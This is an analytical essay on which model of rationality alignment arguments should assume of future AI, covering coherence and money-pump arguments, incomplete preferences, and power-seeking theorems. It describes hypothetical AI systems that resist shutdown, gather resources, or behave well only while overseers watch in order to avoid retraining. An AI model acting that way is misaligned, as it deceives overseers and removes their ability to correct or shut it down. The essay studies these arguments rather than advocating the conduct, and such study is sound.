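# Which model of rationality to assume of future AI in alignment analyses

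## The four models and what each says about a choice

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Some of this research asks whether systems more capable than any that exist would seek power, deceive their overseers or pursue consistent goals. Since nobody can observe a future system's choices, anyone making such an argument has to assume a model of rationality, which is a rule for deriving what the system does from what it wants and believes.

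Alignment researchers have mostly assumed that advanced AI systems will act as expected-utility maximisers, agents that give every outcome a number and pick the option with the highest probability-weighted average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this habit. Economists and psychologists have developed other models because people often do not choose this way. In level-k reasoning, an agent thinks through only a limited number of steps about other players. In quantal response, an agent makes mistakes, but serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. In resource rationality, an agent weighs the benefit of thinking against the time and effort it takes.

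The choice between these models bears on three well-known arguments.

- **Power-seeking.** Power, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, helps with almost any goal, and an agent has more of it if it stays in operation and holds resources. A capable AI system would therefore tend to resist shutdown and gather resources, whatever it finally wanted.
- **Deception.** A system whose goals differ from the intended ones, and which understands that its developers will retrain it if they notice, serves those goals best by behaving well while they are watching. Its good behaviour in testing would then be poor evidence about its behaviour afterwards.
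- **Coherence.** A trader can lead an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A through a circle of swaps, charging a little for each, until the agent holds what it began with and has less money. Capable agents will shed such preferences, the argument runs, and end up acting as expected-utility maximisers.

The first argument goes from the claim that power is useful for achieving ends to the claim that the system will seek power, which assumes something about how the system chooses among its options. Power could be useful to a system that didn't seek it, because the system picked at random or never worked out what it would gain by staying in operation. The deception argument assumes more, since the system must also predict what its overseers will conclude from its behaviour.

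### Maximising expected utility

The classical model goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944. For a finite list of outcomes, the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

where u(o) is the number the agent gives to outcome *o*, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An option with a 60% chance of something worth 10, and otherwise nothing, scores 6. It beats a certain 5. It also beats a certain 5.99, and the agent takes it every time.

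Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist when an agent's preferences meet four conditions, known as axioms. The agent can rank any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Its preferences shift smoothly as probabilities shift (continuity). Replacing the same share of two gambles with the same third outcome doesn't change which one it prefers (independence). Preferences that meet these conditions are coherent, in the sense that a single utility function represents them all. The agent doesn't have to calculate utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did.

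Philosophers dispute whether a capable agent must have coherent preferences. Even if it must, the theorem does not determine the content of u, so an analyst who assumes a maximiser still has to make some assumption about what it wants. The scale of u is also arbitrary, since doubling every value or adding 100 to each changes none of the agent's choices.

### Level-k reasoning

In the deception argument, the outcome also depends on someone else's choice, such as whether an overseer investigates. The probabilities in the formula then include a forecast of what that person will do. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given one's beliefs about what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. It requires players to have correct beliefs about each other as well as to maximise expected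 payoff. Level-k reasoning drops the requirement that beliefs be correct.

The standard illustration is a guessing game. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to simultaneously name a number from 0 to 100, and paid a prize to whoever came closest to a fraction *p* of the average. When *p* is below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. If the highest number named were positive, the target would be below it, and the player who named it would have had a better chance with a lower number.

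Level-k reasoning starts from a player who does not think about the others at all, and builds upward:

a(k) = BR(a(k−1))

where BR stands for best response. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. With *p* at two-thirds, a level-1 player expects an average of 50 and names 33.3, a level-2 player expects 33.3 and names 22.2, and the sequence continues through 14.8 and 9.9 towards 0. It first drops below 1 at level 10.

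Real players stopped much earlier. In the first round, nobody in the sessions with *p* at one-half or two-thirds chose 0, nearly half the choices were near level 1 or level 2, and only 6 to 10% were at level 3 or beyond. The average in the two-thirds sessions was 36.73, so the target was about 24.5. A player who worked out the equilibrium and chose it would have lost to one who stopped at level 2. Guesses fell over four rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning, counted from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. Nagel attributes the fall to players adjusting to experience. Movement towards equilibrium therefore doesn't prove that players are reasoning more deeply.

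The model's weak point is level 0. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, stress that anyone using an iterative model must first specify how level 0 behaves, because the behavior of every higher level is derived from it. If level 0 guesses 100 instead of 50 in the guessing game, level 2 guesses 44.4 instead of 22.2. To apply the model to an AI system and its overseers, the analyst would have to say what an unreflecting overseer does, and I know of no convention for that as natural as picking at random is in the guessing game.

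In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. The levels usually follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts whose only parameter is the mean. If the mean is 1, levels 0 and 1 are equally common, so a level-2 player in the guessing game expects an average of 41.7 and names 27.8. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fits both versions to the choices of language models.

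### Quantal response

A level-k player may hold false beliefs but acts on them without error. Quantal response puts the error in the act of choosing. In its usual, logit form, the probability of an action is

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action *a*, the sum runs over all available actions *b*, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the choice approaches a best response. If two options lie one unit of utility apart, the chooser takes the better one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at λ = 5. With three options worth 10, 9 and 5 and λ at 1, the probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, so the near miss is common and the costly mistake rare.

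The precision parameter λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, note that adding a constant to all payoffs does not change the model's predictions, but multiplying them by a constant does. Multiplying every utility by five has the same effect as raising λ from 1 to 5. A quantal responder's choices therefore depend on the scale of its utility function, unlike a maximiser's. An analyst who applies a value of λ from a small-stakes game to a decision about shutdown is making a strong assumption about how the payoffs in the two settings compare.

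McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended the rule to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds noisily to the others' noisy behaviour. Players have correct beliefs about how the others behave, as in a Nash equilibrium, but do not always choose the best response.

Alignment researchers call the logit rule Boltzmann rationality and have used it chiefly to model people, whose preferences an AI system is supposed to learn from imperfect choices. Choosing this rule over exact maximisation can change what a proof must assume. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who consults several AI systems whose providers play a Nash equilibrium. No provider needs to share her utility function, but some weighted sum of theirs comes close to it. If the user best-responds, the proof that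 she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant requires that such an assistant could teach her exactly which action is best. If she reports her estimates truthfully and chooses by quantal response, she does nearly as well under the weaker condition that the assistant could teach her roughly what each action is worth. A small error in an estimate can change a maximiser's choice when two actions are nearly tied, but it changes logit probabilities only slightly.

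In that theorem, the softer assumption applies only to the human, and the AI is still assumed to be ideal. This split is common in the field and needs to be justified, but it seldom is.

### Resource rationality

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational way of deciding must suit the limits of the mind that uses it. He proposed satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second without looking at the other five, because it pays at least $5.50 in every case. AI researchers later developed this idea into a standard for programs called bounded optimality, which a program meets if it performs at least as well as any other program the same machine could run.

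Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this standard to minds. What the agent optimises is its way of thinking, *h*, from among those it is able to carry out:

h* = argmax { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h] }

An agent that stops to think gives up whatever else it could have done with the same time and mental effort. Suppose a quick rule finds the right answer 80% of the time and uses effort worth 1, while a careful search finds it 99% of the time and uses effort worth 5. When the right answer is worth 10, the quick rule nets 7 on average and the search 4.9. When it is worth 100, the quick rule nets 79 and the search 94. The search becomes the better choice once the right answer is worth more than about 21. The same agent will therefore be sloppy over small matters and careful over large ones, so testing it only on small matters would give a misleading picture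 of it.

Working out the best way of thinking before each decision would itself take a lot of thought. Lieder and Griffiths leave that work to evolution, development and learning, so the agent mostly applies a simple rule it already has. For a language model, the obvious counterpart is training. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2024 training objective of this kind. The objective rewards a chain of reasoning for how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, and subtracts a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word).

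The weakness of the approach is that an analyst who can adjust the costs and the list of available methods after seeing the behaviour can make almost anything look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths prescribe revising the assumed costs and constraints when predictions fail, and they present the framework as a method for building theories, not a finished theory. An argument about future AI has no behaviour to check against yet, so the analyst should state the costs beforehand.

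### Combining the models

The four models describe different things (preferences, beliefs about other players, noise in choosing and the effort of thinking), so they are not strict rivals. Evans and Prokopenko (2021) explain in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* that level-k reasoning keeps best response but doesn't require players' beliefs to match each other's behaviour, whereas quantal response equilibrium requires this match but lets players depart from best response.

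All four models, in their standard forms, include a utility function. If an AI system might not have stable preferences, switching to quantal response doesn't solve the problem, because it only adds noise to choices that are still based on such preferences.

Quantal response and resource rationality overlap further. Let an agent start from default probabilities p(a), and let it pay for moving to new probabilities f(a) in proportion to the information the move takes. It then maximises

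Σ f(a)U(a) − (1/λ) Σ f(a) log[f(a)/p(a)]

and Evans and Prokopenko show that the solution has f(a) proportional to p(a)exp(λU(a)). With equal defaults, that is the logit rule. Take two options worth 1 and 0, with λ at 1. Tossing a coin costs nothing and nets 0.5. Always taking the better option earns 1 but costs 0.69 in information, which leaves 0.31. The logit rule's 73% nets 0.62, more than either. What looks like error from outside can be the best policy once thinking has a price, though only if the price takes this particular form.

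The quantal cognitive hierarchy combines level-k reasoning with quantal response, so each player responds noisily to a mixture of players at lower levels. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models on ten sets of human choices in two-player games, fitting each model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. The best of the established models, which had five parameters, already combined limited depth with noisy choice. A quantal cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters, the average level and the precision, predicted better. When they fitted Nash equilibrium plus random noise, the noise made up well over half of the prediction. Limited depth and the tendency to avoid large mistakes seem to be separate features of how people choose, so a model with only one of them is incomplete.

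### What the limits recover

Each alternative has a limiting case that restores ideal behaviour, at least in part. As λ grows without bound, a single quantal responder becomes a maximiser. As the noise vanishes, McKelvey and Palfrey's logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, though only some Nash equilibria can be reached this way. As the penalty for thinking falls to zero, a resource-rational agent uses the best method it can run, so it fully maximises only if it has a method that does so.

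In the combined models, unlimited precision alone does not ensure a good choice. Evans and Prokopenko give the example of a player who asks for a share of a pie, knowing that a second party will reject any request above 50%. A player with unlimited precision but no foresight ignores the second party's response, asks for 100% and gets nothing. If its foresight is also unlimited, the player asks for 49%, the largest whole percentage certain to be accepted. An AI system could improve greatly in either precision or foresight without improving in the other.

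Raising *k* does not always lead to equilibrium. The guessing game converges because each level's guess is closer to 0 than the last. In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 plays rock, then level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, level 3 plays rock again, and the cycle repeats. No level plays the only Nash equilibrium, which is to choose each move with equal probability.

With noise, however, more precise players do not always end up closer to equilibrium play. Suppose each level responds to the one below by the logit rule, with precision λ and payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Starting from a nearly even mix, successive levels spiral in to the equilibrium when λ is below √3, about 1.73, and spiral away from it when λ is higher. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) builds a general theory on this kind of instability, in which precision rises step by step until mutual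 adjustment is no longer stable, and then stops rising.

### Three uses of a model

How good a model has to be, and in what respect, depends on what the analyst wants from it.

Forecasting a given system is the most demanding use. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say a forecasting model should predict accurately and generalize to new situations. Expected utility can be applied to any situation, but its predictions about people are often wrong. A catalogue of known biases can be accurate in individual cases but gives little guidance on which bias will dominate in a new one. Resource rationality aims for both accuracy and generality. No bounded model is a safe default either. In Evans and Prokopenko's comparison on human data, level-k did better than Nash equilibrium overall but worse in a market-entry game, where it predicts that everyone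 switches abruptly at a threshold, while real players switch gradually. A forecast needs parameters fitted to the system in question and tested on choices not used in the fitting.

An analyst may instead want to describe where rising capability leads. The present value of λ or *k* then matters less than the direction in which it is changing, and the analyst needs to explain which limits on the system fall away and why. Cheaper computation loosens the limits on thinking but does not remove them, and Ho and Griffiths regard the classical theory as an unrealistic ideal for any system with finite computing resources. A maximiser can still be a good approximation for choices that are easy to compute, but a poor one for the rest.

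The third use is to set a worst-case bound, which involves no prediction. Given a harmful utility function, a fixed set of options and fixed information, no agent can achieve more expected utility than the maximiser, by definition. A safeguard that keeps the maximiser's expected utility low therefore keeps every other agent's low too. This is a sound reason to analyse a maximiser, but it is not evidence that future AI will be one, and people arguing about AI risk sometimes mistake the bound for a forecast.

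The bound also covers only harm that the agent is trying to cause. When an agent prefers a safe option to a disastrous one by one unit of utility, a maximiser never picks the disaster, but a quantal responder with precision λ = 5 picks it 0.67% of the time. Over a hundred independent choices, that gives a 49% chance of at least one disaster. The maximiser is therefore the best case for accidents, and a cautious analyst should assume the lowest precision consistent with the evidence.

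## Checking whether an argument may assume an expected-utility maximiser

A worst-case bound holds whether or not anyone ever builds a maximiser. A forecast is different. An analyst who predicts that an AI system will resist shutdown because a maximiser would resist it needs a reason to expect a maximiser. The usual reason is the coherence argument:

1. If an agent's preferences violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, someone can lead it into a dominated strategy, a plan that some other available plan never does worse than and sometimes beats.
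2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents have preferences that meet the axioms, and they act as expected-utility maximisers.

People who use the argument usually also infer that an expected-utility maximiser will behave in a particular way, such as gathering resources. Critics have attacked this inference and both of the argument's premises. Much of the argument can be repaired, but the repaired version is a forecast about how developers will train AI systems, which a theorem can't establish.

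### A money pump, trade by trade

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the first premise with an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose the agent has a mushroom slice and $1.00, and a trader charges one cent per swap. The agent pays to swap mushroom for pineapple, then pineapple for onion, then onion for mushroom. It now has a mushroom slice again, but only $0.97. After 33 such rounds, it has one cent left.

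Refusing every offer would have left the agent with the same slice and the whole dollar, so trading was a dominated strategy. No utility function fits these preferences, because u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion) would make u(onion) greater than itself. Any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would stop the loss, so the pump doesn't show which topping the agent ought to like best.

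The pump works only if the agent cares about the cent, though Yudkowsky notes that the cent can stand for wasted time. The agent must also regard a mushroom slice after three trades as the same outcome as a mushroom slice at the start, and it must not look ahead. Suppose it does look ahead, and knows that the trader will make exactly these three offers and leave at the first refusal. It can foresee that if it traded pineapple for onion, it would accept the last offer too and end up with mushroom. Since it prefers pineapple to mushroom, it would refuse the second offer. It therefore accepts only the first offer, paying one cent for a slice it prefers to the one it started with.

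Philosophers have built more elaborate money pumps for agents with foresight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson as the most extensive version of the case. Gustafsson first argues for completeness, the axiom that the agent can rank any two gambles. He then relies on completeness to argue for the other three axioms, so those arguments lose their support if the first one fails.

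### What the representation theorem proves

An agent's preferences can be represented by the expected value of a utility function if and only if they satisfy all four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem.

The theorem can be thought of as compression. With ten possible outcomes, recording which one the agent prefers in each pair takes 45 entries. If the preferences are complete and transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes holds the same information. Once gambles between the outcomes are allowed, there are infinitely many pairs, but ten numbers are still enough.

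The theorem does not show that any agent, capable or not, meets the axioms. It does not involve trades or losses, and it does not specify what counts as an outcome. In a world without chance, most of the axioms would place no constraint on the agent. The theorem would then imply only that the agent ranks outcomes consistently, and nobody would infer from that alone that an AI system is dangerous.

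In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley turned this into an objection to the first premise. Writers on AI risk often appeal to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Leonard Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem also start from axioms about preference and do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some set of positive probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

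Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but an opponent can deny their premises. Thornley denies one that the money-pump argument for completeness needs.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

An agent that lacks a preference between two things may be indifferent, in which case a small improvement to either one makes the agent prefer it. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the pot that gets an eleventh. The agent may instead have a preferential gap, in which case a small improvement doesn't create a preference. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person who can't rank them probably still can't when somebody adds a dollar to the egg.

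No utility function can represent a gap. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. A utility function would need u(A) = u(B) and u(A−) = u(B), so u(A) = u(A−). But the agent's preference for A over A− requires u(A) > u(A−).

In the money pump for completeness, the agent starts with A, the egg and the dollar. A trader offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−, the egg alone. The agent has no objection to either swap, but if it makes both, it loses a dollar it could have kept.

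But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. When it swapped A for B, it turned down A. Since A− is worse than A, it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

Thornley shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now faces B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, which leaves only C. Choosing C would go against a preference only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have taken a path where every option was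 worse than A. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proves more generally that, with a suitable rule for choosing between plans, an agent with gaps in its preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. In their example, an agent has a slice of mushroom pizza. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank mushroom against anchovy. If it swaps mushroom for anchovy, it will later be able to swap anchovy for pepperoni. But if it refuses every swap in which any of its competing standards ranks the new slice lower, it will keep the mushroom and miss the pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell expect such an agent to commit in advance to certain trades, which would complete its preferences.

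In the discussion beneath *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the agent's short-sighted rule for the loss. An agent that looks ahead sees the pepperoni and makes the first swap. Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which offers will come. Thornley replied that they can treat an uncertain path as a gamble. Suppose the pepperoni offer follows half the time and the agent would accept it with probability *p*. Taking the anchovy then amounts to a 0.5*p* chance of pepperoni and otherwise anchovy, which the agent can compare with mushroom. An agent that has no idea the offer might come will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know that it did, so it has no reason to change.

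A designer or training process might set an agent's preferences to account for consequences the agent doesn't foresee. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability *p* and B otherwise. In some situations choosing B would lead to a later offer of an improved A, and in others choosing A would lead to an improved B. If the two kinds of situation are equally common, the agent misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is, so giving it a fixed preference doesn't help. If the first kind makes up 60% of cases, an agent that always chooses B misses an improvement 40% of the time. To do better, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid the loss even if its preferences still have gaps. Pressure to succeed therefore favours foresight more directly than it favours complete preferences.

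An agent that prefers *x* to *y* has a reason to resist having that preference reversed, because afterwards it would make choices it now considers bad. Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap between *x* and *y* has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference between them. So even if a capable agent can have gaps, they may not last.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. The agents would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so they would have no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. An analyst who assumes an expected-utility maximiser at the outset rules out this design without examining it.

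Like completeness, the continuity axiom, which says that preferences shift smoothly as probabilities do, is hard to defend. The philosopher Adam Bales observes that nobody has produced a true money pump for it. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to remove a 10% risk of some disaster, and also to remove a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. An AI system that assigned infinite disvalue to some harm would behave this way.

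### Whether "maximises expected utility" predicts anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the conclusion would be nearly empty even if the premises were true. Take any agent and write down what it does after every possible history of the world. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximises U perfectly, whatever it does. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, which on this definition is a maximiser that wants to make exactly those twitches. The agent that loses money in the pizza pump also counts as a maximiser, if it wanted to get pineapple at the first offer, onion at the second and mushroom at the third, paying a cent each time.

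The construction depends on defining U over entire histories. If utility instead depends only on the slice and the cash the agent ends up with, and rises with cash, no utility function fits an agent that pays to go in a circle. Restricting utility in this way also makes prediction possible. A function of two or three quantities, fitted to ten choices, predicts the eleventh, whereas a function with a separate value for every history is as long as the record of behaviour it came from and predicts nothing outside that record. Shah accepts much of this, agreeing that a utility function that an agent explicitly represents would have to be fairly simple. Shah would expect an agent that maximised such a function to pursue goals in the ordinary sense most of the time.

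Restricting the utility function to momentary states of the world is too narrow. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because that person wanted the trip. The analyst has to choose and defend a class of functions broader than functions of momentary states but narrower than functions of whole histories. Bales points out that any such restriction brings in knowledge of what future AI would be like, whereas part of the coherence argument's appeal was that it seemed to require none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly note that existing results on what maximisers do, including the theorems on power-seeking, typically need further assumptions of this sort.

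Grace's second answer to Shah is that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, even though an observer may be able to find some utility function that fits its behaviour. Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evenings alone, when it could have had unrestricted use for $5. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if the mechanism behind its choices favours both gym access and saving money, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, then it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards. In that case the program, its makers and its users all have a reason to change how it chooses.

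This answer requires the system to have internal preferences that are distinct from its behaviour. Grace admits that it is unclear what would count as such a preference in a given system, and that the argument may not apply to a system that has none.

### What coherence costs

The second premise is that capable agents avoid dominated strategies. Bales replies, as do Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that avoiding all of them can leave an agent worse off overall.

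The gain is smaller than the pizza example suggests. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, has the goods to trade and wants to exploit it. People mostly exploit others in different ways, such as through false information, threats or a better understanding of the market, and a perfectly coherent agent is vulnerable to all of these. Bales also notes that organisations can succeed despite being incoherent. Companies decide by majority vote, for example, even though this can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, a board made up of these three prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

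Coherent choice is hard mainly because of the computation it needs. Suppose an agent can buy or leave each of 30 items. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, the agent needs only 30 numbers. If the items affect each other's value, there are about 1.07 billion bundles and there may be no shortcut to comparing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a similar 2022 result by Modibo Camara, who found that an agent can compute coherent choices in reasonable time for certain simple classes of utility function, but has to approximate for a large class of others. So under the resource-rational model, an agent's best way of thinking within its computational limits may be an incoherent one.

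Removing incoherence also takes effort that could go into improving other abilities. Bales adds a case in which an AI system shapes its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor could not have all three preferences, and it might pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying to make things worse.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this in Arbital's article, acknowledging that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He argues that if a powerful system goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, humans won't be able to spot the circles either, and may as well treat the system as coherent. This supports a limited kind of prediction. A weak chess player can be confident that a strong program will win without being able to work out its next move. Yudkowsky's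 reply gives less support to an argument that depends on what the system will do at a particular decision, since an analyst who can't find the best option can't predict that the system will take it.

### Coherence as a forecast about training

These objections defeat the claim that capable agents must maximise expected utility, but not the weaker claim that something pushes agents in that direction. Grace sees three ways this could happen: an agent may revise its own preferences when it notices a conflict, designers or selection procedures may remove waste to improve results, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

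Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to end up with preferences similar to those it started with. A creature that trades one red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate such as twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting an intricate sequence of trades for its own sake, as Shah's construction allows. It will also waste less, and so push harder towards whatever it already favoured. But Grace claims only that there is a force towards coherence, of unknown strength. People still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, even though such a force could have acted on them for hundreds of thousands of years.

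Yudkowsky's own reply to Shah relies on training. Almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will give low grades to strategies that run in circles. A system could in principle have an overriding preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference. If developers keep rewarding success at long tasks, they will select systems that steer effectively towards outcomes.

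This argument is better than the one from theorems, but it depends on two predictions that each need their own support. The first is that developers will keep training systems on the results of long tasks, and the second is that this training will produce systems that care about outcomes in general. *Foom and Doom 2* considers one way the second could happen, in which a system has both preferences about outcomes and preferences of other kinds, and those about outcomes come to dominate as it reflects. A commenter on that essay objects that Yudkowsky never states that all of an advanced system's preferences would concern future outcomes. The argument doesn't require that they all do, because a system with a few other commitments could still be dangerous. How dangerous would depend on whether those commitments included accepting shutdown.

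*Contra "Strong Coherence"* makes the opposite forecast, which its author labels low-confidence speculation. It predicts that training will strengthen many separate influences on decisions, each active only in some contexts, and will never replace them with a single fixed utility function. Its example is evolution, which selected mammals for reproductive success but produced animals that value play and friendship for their own sake. This is good evidence that selecting for an outcome need not produce an agent that wants it. It is weaker evidence against coherence, since an animal may pursue play and friendship without much waste. One reply beneath the essay is that systems with context-dependent values could still build a separate system that does maximise something, as people are trying to do now. In that case, a later system might be a maximiser even if the first advanced systems were not.

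Training corrects a flaw in proportion to how often it comes up and how much it reduces reward, so we can roughly estimate how strong the selection against it is. If a circular preference reduces a system's reward by 1% in one training episode out of a thousand, its average reward falls by 0.001%, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. A habit of abandoning long tasks halfway would reduce reward far more and wouldn't last. So we can reasonably expect a system to be approximately coherent in the kinds of choice that training often tests, and be less confident about the rest. Bales reaches a similar position by weighing advantages and disadvantages. This position is a problem for arguments about AI risk, because training may rarely test decisions about shutdown or seizing resources.

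The mathematical claim and the forecast therefore need different kinds of support. To prove the mathematical claim, someone would have to add premises that exclude Thornley's agent, justify continuity without a money-pump argument, and specify what counts as an outcome; experiments on AI systems would not help. The forecast doesn't need a theorem, but it does need evidence that systems become more coherent as they are trained longer or made larger, and that this coherence extends to situations unlike those in training. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* asks for such demonstrations, and researchers have begun to measure the coherence of language models' preferences.

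### Checks before writing "the AI maximises expected utility"

An analyst making a forecast should work through these steps in order, but one using the maximiser only as a worst-case bound can skip most of them.

1. Define the outcomes and the class of utility functions, then name some behaviour that the assumption rules out. If there is none, Shah's objection applies and the assumption is doing no work.

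2. Find out which axioms the argument uses. An argument that a system will resist shutdown may need only a stable preference for continuing to run. In that case the analyst should argue for that preference directly, since Thornley's proposed agents lack it and could still be capable.

3. Check whether the evidence could have revealed a gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting preference data, which forces a choice between every pair and doesn't allow the answer that two options are incomparable. Forced choices can also make a fully rational subject look error-prone. Small improvements help to separate the two. Suppose a system picks A over a slightly worse A− 99% of the time and splits evenly between A and B. If it follows the logit rule, it should pick A− over B only 1% of the time. If it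 has a gap, it will go on splitting about evenly.

4. Describe the training that would produce a maximiser: what it rewards, over how long a task, and how often it includes choices like the one in the argument.

5. Ask whether the system could compute the best option in that choice with the time and information it would have. Where it couldn't, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other ways to analyse it. One is to reason from the training process or algorithm, another from what economic competition or evolution would favour, and a third from the limits on its computation.

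6. Try a narrower sentence. "On long software tasks, the system reliably takes actions that make success more likely, and removing an obstacle is often such an action" gives a reader something to test. If the argument still goes through with that sentence in place of "the AI maximises expected utility", the analyst should use the narrower one.

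## Rerunning a power-seeking argument under each model

The best-known theorems about power-seeking began as theorems about optimal behaviour, but much of the argument still holds when the AI is not a maximiser. It carries over as a count of how many goals favour staying in operation, and this count can apply even to a system that pursues nothing. Claims about what a system will do to stay in operation or gather resources depend much more on how it chooses.

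### From optimal policies to retargetable procedures

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the original result for Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting over time. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, each action moves it to a next state, sometimes at random, and a reward function gives every state a number. A reward *t* steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

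They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there on:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total that an optimal agent earns starting from state *s*, and R(s) is the reward of *s* itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The average runs over possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that can settle in one state but visit the other only every second step has power of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

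These figures depend on the assumed rewards. To remove that dependence, Turner and colleagues take any set of beliefs about the reward function and swap the rewards among the states in every possible way. If the options available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has more power than the second in at least as many swapped versions as the reverse. By a companion theorem, when two actions lead into separate regions and the first region's options include a copy of the second's, the first action is optimal at least as often. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so almost any region with more options includes a copy of it. In this sense, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

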